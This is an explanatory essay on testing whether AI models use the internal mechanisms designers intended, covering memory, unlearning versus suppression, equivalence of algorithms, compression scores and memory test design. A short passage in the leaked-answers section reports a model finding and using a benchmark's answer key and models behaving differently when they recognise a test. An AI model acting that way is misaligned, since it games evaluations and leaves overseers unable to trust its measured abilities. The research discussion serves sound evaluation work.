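# Testing whether AI systems have the internal mechanisms their designers intended

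## Memory, forgetting and other internal mechanisms in AI models

An AI system's internal mechanism consists of the parts and steps that turn its input into its output. The intended mechanism is the one its designers built in, trained for or expected. For example, a company that gives an assistant a notebook expects it to look facts up there, and a team that trains a model to forget a hazardous topic expects the training to remove that knowledge. Counting correct answers cannot show whether a system works as intended, because a correct answer that should have come from the notebook may have come from something the model learned in training. Tests that might show this draw on a few ideas from computer science and the study of the human mind.

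### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The program that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting text is called a completion, and evaluators usually score it against a reference answer. They can also score the probabilities directly. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode, and the average number of bits per token over a text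 is the model's compression score.

An AI model computes with two sets of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model computes and stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. The context is the text the model has for the current answer, which includes the question, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents that came with them.

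Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention lets each position draw on other positions by comparing its query, a list of numbers, with a key from each position up to that point. It turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one and mixes in information from those positions in those proportions. When a model completes "The capital of France is", for example, attention can bring in information from "France". The feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cautiously reports a common hypothesis that attention reads from the context while the feed-forward layers hold associations from training, such as the link from France to Paris, and notes that this division has exceptions.

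### Where a model can hold information

Zhang and colleagues define memory broadly, as a lasting state, written during training or use, that the system can later read and that then systematically affects its output. By this definition, a model has several kinds of memory, and forgetting is a different process in each.

Parametric memory is information in a model's weights. Yuri Kuratov, who leads a research group on models with memory at the Russian institute AIRI, compares it to long-term memory in an interview in Kommersant, *Забывчивый «Трансформер»* ("The Forgetful Transformer", 2026). It changes after training only if someone trains the model further. Many facts and skills share the same weights, so further training can make a model forget things unintentionally. Kuratov gives the example of a model that can tell cats from dogs but may lose that skill if its developers go on to train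 it on apples and pears, because the new training alters the weights the skill depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Shared weights also complicate unlearning, the attempt to remove specified knowledge from a trained model. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), notes that information inside a model is harder to locate than a record in a database, and that parametric memory offers the weakest support for auditing a deletion.

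Information in the context lasts only as long as the text, or the activations that the program saved from it, remain available. Here forgetting means that old text drops out of the window or that the program discards saved activations to free space. A partial discard can leave traces. The model computed the activations of later tokens while the earlier sentence was still there, and those later activations may carry some of its content. The opposite also occurs. Zhang and colleagues stress that information can be visible without being usable, since models make poorer use of evidence in the middle of a long context. (Usage varies here: Han and colleagues count activations and caches as parametric memory, whereas Zhang and colleagues reserve the term for the weights, which is the clearer use.)

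A recurrent model, by contrast, keeps a running state, a fixed quantity of numbers that it updates with each new token, and does not go back to the earlier text. This takes less computation on long texts than a transformer, where, as Kuratov explains, computation grows with the square of the context length. He reports that the Recurrent Memory Transformer, a hybrid design he worked on, handled 11 million tokens. But a fixed-size state cannot keep every detail of a text of any length, so some forgetting is inherent in the design, either because old content fades or because new content overwrites it.

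External memory is stored outside the model's weights, in a database, a search index or a file of notes. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often keep such notes between sessions. A system can forget a record simply by deleting it or letting it expire. When the system retrieves a record, it copies the text into the context, so the text is temporarily in both the external memory and the context.

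Zhang and colleagues propose telling the types of memory apart by switching sources off. If the model still answers reliably without retrieval, tools or saved sessions, they attribute the answer to parametric memory. If it answers only while the information is in the context, and its position there matters, they attribute the answer to contextual memory. If the answer depends on retrieved documents and can cite them, they attribute it to external memory. This is a sensible starting point, but it establishes only which memory is sufficient to produce the answer. When a fact is in both the weights and the notes, the method does not show which one produced the answer on an ordinary run.

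### Removal, suppression and failure to retrieve

Suppose an assistant's notes contain a customer's old address, and one day the assistant stops giving it. The cause may be removal, meaning that someone deleted the record and every copy of it. It may be suppression, in which the record is still in the system but a filter intercepts it before it reaches the model. Or it may be retrieval failure, in which nobody changed anything but a search for "where does she live" fails to match a record consisting of a street and a postcode, although a better query would find it. The customer sees the same result in each case. An engineer can look for the record in the database, but a model's weights contain no such record to inspect.

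*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to distinguish removal from suppression. It defines true unlearning as making sensitive content, such as the correct answer to a question about an invented author, unrecoverable from both the outputs and the internal activations. The paper derives an upper bound on the information about this content in the output and a lower bound on the information about it in the activations. The upper bound can become very small if the decoder, which converts activations into output, is insensitive to the content. The lower bound depends only on the layers before the decoder and stays above zero whatever the decoder does. For example, suppose one activation is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, with both equally likely. The activation carries one bit of information about the answer, even if the decoder always prints "I don't know" and so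 transmits none of it.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the same situation in a network small enough to measure. The network compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter hidden list and then reconstructs the original. The experimenters froze the compressing half and trained the reconstructing half until its output for one feature, B, became small. The hidden list still carried B as before, because the compressing half had not changed. They then moved a single number, the bias of B's output, back towards its old value and measured the response. They note that a larger output alone would not show recovery, because a working detector has to distinguish inputs that contain B from inputs that do not.

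The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes degrees of unlearning. The weakest is behavioural suppression, where ordinary prompts no longer bring out the knowledge. Next is a weakening of the internal representations, and the strongest is true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker with access to the weights. The survey classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as behavioural suppression and regards true forgetting in large models as an open problem.

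Removal also needs a standard. *Position* (2026), which objects to the loose use of the term "machine unlearning", uses a model retrained without the data in question. This standard ensures the removal of data but not necessarily of knowledge, because the retrained model may still produce the answer if the rest of the training text supports it. For example, removing one newspaper's election reports from the training data does not remove the election result. A claim of removal should therefore specify whether it concerns the influence of certain documents or the fact itself.

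Retrieval failure appears to be common in ordinary use, even without unlearning. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, either alone or followed by a direct question. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it without the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. Frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

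The gap is partly due to the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks but counts as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. The original passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Still, the recovery of missing facts through reasoning is hard to explain if those facts were absent, which is a good reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof that a fact was removed.

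### What "intended" can mean

Designers intend a mechanism in one of several senses, and each leaves something different to find out.

Designers may build forgetting into the architecture. A recurrent model might multiply its old state by 0.9 at every step and add new content, so that an input retains about 12% of its original strength after 20 steps. Anyone can confirm the multiplication by reading the code, but that doesn't establish that information fades. If the network learns to include a tenth of the old state in the new content, the two contributions add up to the whole of the old state and cancel the fading.

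A team that wants a model to lose a piece of knowledge can penalise every answer that contains it during training. Because the penalty applies to outputs, any internal process that avoids those answers will satisfy it. *Position* therefore classifies such methods as suppression and denies that they provide a criterion for deletion.

Designers may also expect a mechanism that they did not build. Language models often fail to recall a fact in reverse, although it is natural to assume that they store it like a record that can be read from either end. Nobody programs them to do so. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can answer where the band Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there. In their tests, models had no such disadvantage with reverse questions when they could pick the answer from a list, so the problem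 seems to lie in recall.

### The same answers by different means

Suppose two programs add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up each pair in a table of 10,000 sums. The other adds digit by digit and carries, as children learn to do at school. For 57 + 68, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 5, 6 and 1, and prints 125. A tester who tries all 10,000 pairs will get the same answers from both programs. But if the tester tries 100 + 1, the first program has no entry to look up, while the second prints 101.

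Damage also distinguishes the table from the carrying program. A fault in one cell of the table makes one sum wrong, while a fault in the program's rule for 7 + 8 makes at least a hundred wrong, because it affects every pair with a 7 above an 8 in the units column.

Testing larger numbers will not always expose a difference between programs. A program that adds by counting up one at a time from the first number gives the same answer as the carrying program for every pair of whole numbers. They differ only in the amount of work. For 57 + 68, counting takes 68 steps, while carrying takes two columns.

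The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two systems weakly equivalent when they have the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence also requires that they use the same algorithm and data structure, and hence the same functional architecture, meaning the system's basic operations and its way of encoding, storing and retrieving information. The counting and carrying programs are weakly equivalent, but the table and the carrying program are weakly equivalent only over the range that the tester tried.

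Whether two algorithms are the same depends on what counts as a single step. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book, Pylyshyn proposes comparing how effort grows with the input. If a machine can fetch a table entry by name, looking one up takes roughly the same number of steps however large the table is. On a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Pylyshyn compares growth rather than total time because a faster machine shortens the total. He regards matching growth as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. The method suits people and calculators better than it suits a language model that answers at once, because a standard transformer sends every token through the same layers however hard the sum is.

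Pylyshyn also warned against inferring a mechanism from a regularity in behaviour. In *What is Cognitive Science?* he imagines a box that emits electrical spikes. A double spike normally comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. An engineer could easily build a model that reproduces this regularity and would learn almost nothing about the box, which transmits English words in Morse code. The double spike is the letter i, the single spike is e, the longer pattern is c, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box were given German words, the regularity would disappear with no change to the wiring. It is easy to make the same mistake with a language model, since a regularity in its completions may come from its training text and reveal little about how it computes.

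The neuroscientist David Marr arrived at a related distinction by studying vision. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, a 1976 memo, Marr and the physicist Tomaso Poggio described four levels at which one needs to understand a nervous system: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the particular mechanisms that implement the algorithms, and the hardware. Poggio later recalled that the scheme grew out of work on the fly's visual system, in which the top level had been the organism's behaviour, and that Marr insisted on replacing it with computation.

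Marr's later and better-known version has three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. Computational theory covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or paid for in separate piles, and a refund cancels a purchase. Representation and algorithm covers how the register adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals and working from the right, carrying as it goes. Hardware implementation covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register on entirely different hardware. Marr also observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance, as the table and the carrying program do at 100.

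Most claims about intended mechanisms belong to Marr's middle level, which covers how a system computes its outputs, but their wording often makes this unclear. "The model forgets old details" may mean that the details fade from its running state, which is a claim at this level, or only that its answers no longer contain them, which is a claim about what the model computes.

It is disputed whether external evidence can show which algorithm a system uses. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a reply to the search for strong equivalence in psychology, argues that the available evidence, including processing times and verbal reports, cannot decide between rival algorithms unless the states in the algorithm correspond to types of brain state. Psychologists would then have to study the brain at the same time. Researchers with access to an AI model's weights are in a better position because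 they can record every activation and alter any part of the network, but they still have to work out which activations, if any, correspond to the steps of the proposed algorithm.

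## Why completions and compression scores leave the mechanism open

Any finite test leaves some inputs untried, and systems that agree on the test can disagree on the rest, as the table of sums and the carrying program did at 100 + 1. A program that decides on loans from 20 yes-or-no facts about the applicant has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If a tester tries 10,000 of them and finds every decision correct, the program could still approve or reject each of the other 1,038,576, so the results fit 2 to the power of 1,038,576 different rules. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not determine which of the rules the program follows.

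In this form, the argument would stop anyone from concluding even that a pocket calculator adds. Nearly all of the rules included in its count are absurd, like a rule that reverses its decision for only one combination of facts. The argument has force when training could plausibly have produced a rival mechanism that gives different answers on important inputs missing from the test. Suppose that in the lender's records, people with high incomes are nearly always homeowners. A program that checks income and a program that checks home ownership will then get almost the same score, though they will make different decisions about well-paid tenants. Another 100,000 ordinary records would do little to tell the programs apart, but a few hundred records of well-paid tenants would probably be enough.

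If two mechanisms give the same output on every input a system will ever receive, users have little reason to care which one it has, but the difference matters to anyone who plans to change the system. For example, an assistant that reads a customer's address from its notes and an assistant that learned the address in training may give the same answer every day. If the customer asks the company to delete the address, erasing it from the notes is enough for the first assistant but not for the second.

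A tester could find out which mechanism an ordinary program uses by reading its code. A trained model has no such code to read because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, its designers specify how it learns but not what it learns.

An older version of the argument concerns the Turing test, which a machine passes if human judges who converse with it by text cannot distinguish it from a person. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) report an objection that they trace to the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle: a machine could pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Such a table may be too large to exist, but Legg and Hutter point out that the objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour. They also mention David Dowe's remedy of requiring the machine to hold a compressed representation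 of its subject, which would rule out a table that spells out every reply.

Averaging scores across settings can also hide differences between systems. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose one system always succeeds in one kind of setting and never in another, while a second system succeeds half the time in both. If the two settings are tested equally often, both systems average 50%. More runs will not distinguish them unless the evaluator reports the settings separately.

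### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Much of the training data for large models comes from the web, which also contains many tests and their answers. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its material appears in the training data. The model may then have memorised the answers, so a mechanism close to the lookup table becomes a plausible alternative after all.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked 31 language models for contamination. Their method looks at the 20% of tokens in a test item to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. New text usually contains some surprises, so if even these tokens have high probabilities, the model has probably seen the item before. The results suggested that Alibaba's Qwen models had seen training questions from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and even test questions from MATH.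 The Qwen models also scored higher in mathematics than the trend across the other models predicted.

Answers can leak during the test itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research, and used it. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

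A model can still score well on a clean test by using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data at hand but not in general, as home ownership does in the loan example. Models can learn shortcuts from regularities as ordinary as sentence order.

### Reciting facts without being able to answer questions about them

A model that correctly states where Abraham Lincoln was born may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have been trained on the same question and answer from the web. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this ambiguity by generating six-sentence biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and city of work, always in that order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on these texts alone, then trained them further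 on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had been trained on the biography of every person in the test, but not on any questions about them.

While training on the biographies, the models learned to predict the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. On the test questions, a model with 124 million parameters (the individual weights) averaged 9.7%, and more than half of that came from birth dates, where it scored 33%. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

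To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They used the probes at several points in each biography to predict the facts still to come. For the employer, accuracy stayed at about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The models had linked the employer to all the text before it, including the birth date and the university, and the person's name alone was not enough to predict it. Birth dates were the exception because they came straight after the name.

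When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%, and the probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. Rewording without shuffling brought accuracy only to 41%. Shuffling seems to matter so much because it leaves the name as the only cue that always precedes the fact.

The models with and without the shortcut would both do very well if a tester gave them the opening of a training biography and asked for the rest. Their performance would differ if the tester gave them only the name. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between the facts models encode and the facts they can recall, but in this controlled experiment the researchers knew exactly what the models had read.

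High accuracy on the questions also doesn't show what mechanism produced the answers or how it developed. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in training from the start, a model trained on only one biography per person reached 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half. The model learned facts from the questions first and connected them with the biographies later, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass the test. Adding varied biographies of other people also raised accuracy on people whose biographies stayed the same, from 4.4% to 86.8%, according to an account of the research in Search Engine Journal.

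The experiment used small models and artificial texts. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, large commercial models can answer such questions because the web repeats well-known facts in many wordings and orders. Facts that appear on only one page are probably closer to those in the experiment.

### The same answer from different internal states

A new kind of question exposed the shortcut in the biography models. In other cases, the answer stays the same and the change is visible only in the activations. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They took multiple-choice questions about images and shifted, cropped, scaled or rotated the images, or printed text over them, without changing the correct answers. They recorded which option the model chose and how far the activations in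 its last layer moved, relative to the average distance between the activations for unrelated images.

In the smallest Qwen3-VL model tested, which has 2 billion parameters, shifting an image moved the activations about 4% as far as replacing it with an unrelated image did. Printing a phrase such as "Answer is X" over the image moved them 78% as far, but changed the option the model chose in only 19% of trials.

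The 78% figure averages over all trials, including those in which the answer changed, and the spread around it is very large. It also comes from answers that the model worded freely, so some of the movement may reflect different wording. But wording cannot explain why the activations just before the model began to answer also moved much further under printed text than under shifting.

A model's activations can change while its mechanism stays the same. A calculator adds both 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 and displays 8 each time, but its internal state differs. Similarly, a model that reads images well should register words printed across one. Wani and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than mechanistic, which seems right. Still, their results undermine the assumption that a stable answer reflects stable processing. The instability can also show up in the answers, since the model changed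 its answer on at least one altered version of 37.6% of the images. *Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that activations and output scores from a single run help predict which answers will later prove inconsistent.

Higher scores did not bring more stability either. The model with 4 billion parameters was more accurate on the original images than the one with 2 billion (65.4% versus 61.7%), but printed text changed more of its answers (27% versus 19%).

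### Prediction as compression

A compression score uses the probability a model assigns to every token in a text, not just the answer it chooses. This provides far more data, and compression is the basis of a long-standing proposal for measuring intelligence.

A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. In arithmetic coding, the sender and receiver both have the model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, and divides that part in the same way for the token after it. After a token with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/4, the remaining interval has length 1/8, and identifying it takes about three binary digits. The receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the text. This method comes very close to the theoretical minimum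 number of bits. A model that gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next therefore compresses the text into fewer bits, and the usual training of a language model minimises this same quantity.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the link between prediction and coding to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of text compression, which Legg and Hutter liken to exercises in which people fill in the missing words of a passage. Counting how often each letter occurs gives only modest compression. To do much better, a program needs to capture grammar, facts about the world and the logic of an argument. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1. They add that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well would also be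 able to pass the Turing test, because it would have to give high probabilities to the replies people actually make. The Hutter Prize, which dates from 2006, originally applied the idea to a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia.

Compression also offers an answer to the lookup-table objection if the size of the program is counted, because a program that contains the whole text saves nothing. Evaluators of language models usually leave out the model's size, on the grounds that it is negligible relative to a large enough volume of text. They then have to test on text the model has not seen, since it could otherwise score well by memorising the text.

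Huang and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that such scores track ability. They measured how well their 31 models compressed recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with average scores on 12 benchmarks. They measured compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of three areas: knowledge, coding and mathematics. A straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

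In coding, this trend held for Jamba, a hybrid of transformer and recurrent layers, as well as for ordinary transformers. Huang and colleagues count that in favour of compression as a general measure. It is also a good reason not to infer a model's mechanism from its score, since architectures that handle earlier text quite differently can get the same score. The study covered only models that had not yet been further trained to follow instructions, and it gave every model just 1,900 tokens of context, so it did not test memory over long texts. The correlation weakened considerably when the text did not match the benchmark, for example when compression of code was compared with scores on general knowledge.

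In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the coding part of the method to newer models and found no clear relationship. They then tested a wider range of programming languages and tasks, and gave every model a little extra training so that it answered in the expected format. The relationship reappeared as a logarithmic curve, and they suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve.

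*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the measure from models alone to agentic systems, in which a model works with tools and other software. A better score for such a system could come entirely from the tools or other software.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 is a name that last appeared many pages earlier. A model that retrieves the name gives it a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. A model without long-range memory spreads its probability over many plausible names and gives the right one 0.01, for a loss of 6.64 bits. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the difference is only about 0.0065 bits per token. If the first model averages 3 bits per token, a total failure of its long-range memory would raise that score only from 3.0000 to 3.0065. The second model could make up the difference by raising the probability of every other token by less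 than half a per cent, say from 0.500 to 0.5023. A transformer whose memory fades by design could therefore match the score of one that retains every name.

Real texts contain such tokens too. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, looked for them in 32,000-token passages from government reports. They had a reference model predict each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only a nearby stretch. They kept the tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 0.14 with the full text, and at least seven times the probability it gave with only the nearby stretch.

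Distant text also helps in smaller ways. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting. Losing distant text completely would therefore hurt prediction more than the example implies. But much of this broad benefit may come from topic and style, which a model could keep in a rough summary, while it can hardly supply a particular name without having kept that name.

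Qiao and colleagues deal with the problem by averaging over only the selected tokens, which would raise the score in the example from 0.15 to 6.64 bits. This is a much better test of whether distant text affects the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the model looked back at the name or carried it forward in a running state.

Averages hide other abilities too. Engineers often shrink a trained model by deleting some of its weights or storing them less precisely. They also call this compression, but it is different from compressing text. They often check the result with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average bits per token. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested shrunken models on financial tasks. One kept much of its ability to classify texts but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions, and a single perplexity value cannot represent both results. *Predicting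 LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy in shrunken models ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another. Part of the reason is that accuracy depends only on which option ranks highest. If shrinking halves the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.01 and that of the wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.005, each takes one more bit to encode, but the right answer still ranks higher.

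A model can have a better average score and still make more mistakes. Suppose one model answers a series of yes-or-no questions, giving the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time. It is always right and needs 0.74 bits per question. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth. It gets 10% of the questions wrong but needs an average of only 0.35 bits per question. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of trade-off and showed that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. They also proved, for a broad class of transformers, that if a model predicts any text accurately and confidently, there must be another text that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts incorrectly. The proof does not show how common such texts are.

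*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that when compression lowers a model's overall performance by a given amount, the loss of each particular ability is largely the same across model families. Someone who knows how other models failed can therefore use a single overall score to infer much of the detail about which tasks will suffer. But two models can fail the same tasks while working differently inside.

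### Does good compression require the right structure?

The best defense of compression scores is that predicting varied text very well requires understanding what it is about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has illustrated this with a detective story. To predict the name that the detective reveals at the end, a model has to follow the facts, lies and motives in the plot.

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts relate. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and what is predictable need not be stored separately. Johannes Kepler, for instance, compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding, but they do not equate the two, since a stenographer could shorten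 Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand and learn nothing about the planets.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, offer some experimental support for the link between compression and finding the right rule. They used puzzles that show several pairs of coloured grids, each pair following the same hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. For each puzzle, they trained a network with only 76,000 parameters from scratch, using no other data. Training searched for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the network's answer for the missing grid. This solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while a more conventional network that also learned from one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%. Searching for a short description evidently does lead to the hidden rule in many cases. But Liao and Gu also designed the network to treat rotations, reflections and exchanges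 of colour as equivalent by default, so compression alone does not explain the result.

Even if strong compression requires a grasp of structure, a system's designers still need to know which structure the system has grasped. The biography models with the shortcut had learned a real pattern in their training text, in which the birth date, university and other preceding details together determine the employer. This let them predict the facts almost perfectly, but answering a user who asks where someone works requires a link from the name alone to the employer. Testing the models on the same biographies with the sentences reordered would expose the shortcut, because they would need many more bits for each fact. But the evaluator would first have to suspect that the order mattered, and detecting the shortcut would then depend mostly on the choice of text.

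Queloz and Beckmann themselves give a reason to expect unfamiliar structures. People have to demonstrate their understanding to others and pass it on, which pushes them towards a few simple principles. A system that learns only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for people to follow. If they are right, a good compression score is some evidence that a model has found structure, but weak evidence that it has found the structure its designers intended.

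Even perfect compression would not always show which mechanism a system uses. The counting program and the carrying program would both give every answer in any file of correct sums a probability of 1, so each answer would take zero bits to encode. Including the program's size in the score would penalise a huge table of sums, but it would not reveal whether a particular system counts or carries. Compression also doesn't show where a system keeps its information, which *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* treats as a separate question from how well the system compresses. If an assistant gives a customer's address a probability of 0.9, the address takes 0.15 bits to encode whether it came from the assistant's notes or from its weights.

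## Stating the intended mechanism as a claim that a test can refute

A company's claim that its assistant has "memory" is hard to refute. The company can cite any fact the assistant recalls as evidence of memory and blame any failure on the wording of the question or an unlucky run. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies which part of the system should do what, and which results would show that it doesn't.

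Suppose the designers of a cooking assistant intend it to save users' allergies in an external memory and look them up when choosing recipes. In March a user mentions that she is allergic to cashews, and in June, in a new conversation, she asks for a vegetable curry. The assistant suggests one without cashews. But plenty of curries contain no cashews, so the suggestion alone is weak evidence that the assistant saved the allergy, found the record or used it to choose the recipe.

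### Five stages of remembering

A system with an external memory has to write a fact to the memory, keep it there, read it back, use it in an answer and delete it on request, and each of these stages needs its own claim.

| Stage | What should happen, and where | Rival explanation | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The language model calls a save function, and the storage program creates a record | The allergy exists only in the old conversation, which the program pastes into new ones | After the March conversation the store has no record, or a wrong one such as "dislikes cashews" |
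| Keep | The database preserves the record until June | The record disappears, and the assistant gets the allergy from elsewhere, such as an account profile | The record is missing or different in June, though nobody asked for a change |
| Read | The search program finds the record and copies it into the context | The assistant answers without the record | The log shows no copy of the record in the context |
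| Use | The model takes the record into account when it chooses a recipe | The model avoids nuts for everyone | The model suggests cashews as often with the record as without it |
| Drop | The storage program deletes the record and every copy | A filter hides the record, or a copy survives in a summary | The assistant still avoids cashews more often than it does for users who never mentioned an allergy |

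A single recall score combines failures from every stage. If writing, keeping, reading and using the record each succeed 95% of the time, independently, the assistant takes the allergy into account about 81% of the time. An assistant whose store works perfectly but whose model fails to use the record in 19% of conversations gets the same score, but needs a different repair.

The use stage is the easiest to misjudge. A tester can change "cashews" in the record to "sesame" and ask for a recipe again. If the model uses the record, it should now avoid sesame. An assistant that always recommends plain rice will not react to the change, but neither will a capable assistant that ignores only its memory. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a test with one such change cannot distinguish a system that ignores a particular input from one that ignores everything. The tester therefore has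 to change the request as well, for instance by asking for a dessert. If the answer follows the request but not the record, the assistant is ignoring its memory specifically. The plain-rice assistant would also pass any test that only checks for the absence of cashews. Running the same assistant without the record, as a blind baseline, exposes this problem because the baseline passes too.

### Whether the evidence can settle the claim

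Some claims cannot be established however many trials the tester runs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a precise condition for this in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Among all the mechanisms that would make a claim false, they find the one whose results would be hardest to tell apart from those of the actual system. The information distance is the average information per trial that separates the two. If it is zero, no amount of data from that experiment can establish the claim. If it is positive, consider a test that is sure to confirm a true claim and has a risk of at most α of confirming a false one. The average number of trials it needs is at least ln(1/α) divided by the distance.

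Suppose the claim is that the assistant's recipe follows the edited record in more than half of all trials. If the true rate is 90%, the nearest mechanism that would falsify the claim follows the record exactly half the time. The distance between the two is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With α at 5%, the minimum number of trials is 3.0/0.37, or about eight. If the true rate is only 60%, the distance falls to 0.02 and the minimum rises to about 150 trials.

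The distance also depends on what the tester records. He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities at the delay tested, so outputs at that delay can't show which network is which. Recording one internal unit produced odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units produced the same odds in about four trials.

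The logical form of a claim also affects how much testing it needs. One convincing demonstration can show that the assistant can get the allergy from the store, but showing that it gets the allergy only from the store, which a promise of deletion depends on, requires the tester to exclude every other source. He and colleagues measured this difference in language models using attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side within a layer. Showing that no single head was enough for a task took about 1,000 interventions per model, while showing the same for every pair of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000.

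A flaw in a test's design may not show in its results. Suppose a tester looks only at conversations where the assistant mentioned the allergy and checks whether the record was in the context. It probably will be nearly every time, because the tester has left out the conversations in which reading failed. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes a similar problem in measurements taken during training, where the behaviour under study determined which cases entered the sample. It concludes that before taking a measurement, researchers should prove that it can answer their question.

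### Controls to fix in advance

A test needs a reference model that has the mechanism and one that lacks it. For the cooking assistant, the first could be an ordinary program that fetches the record and rejects every recipe containing the listed ingredient. The second could be the assistant with its store disconnected. The test is faulty if it finds no memory in the program or finds memory in the disconnected assistant.

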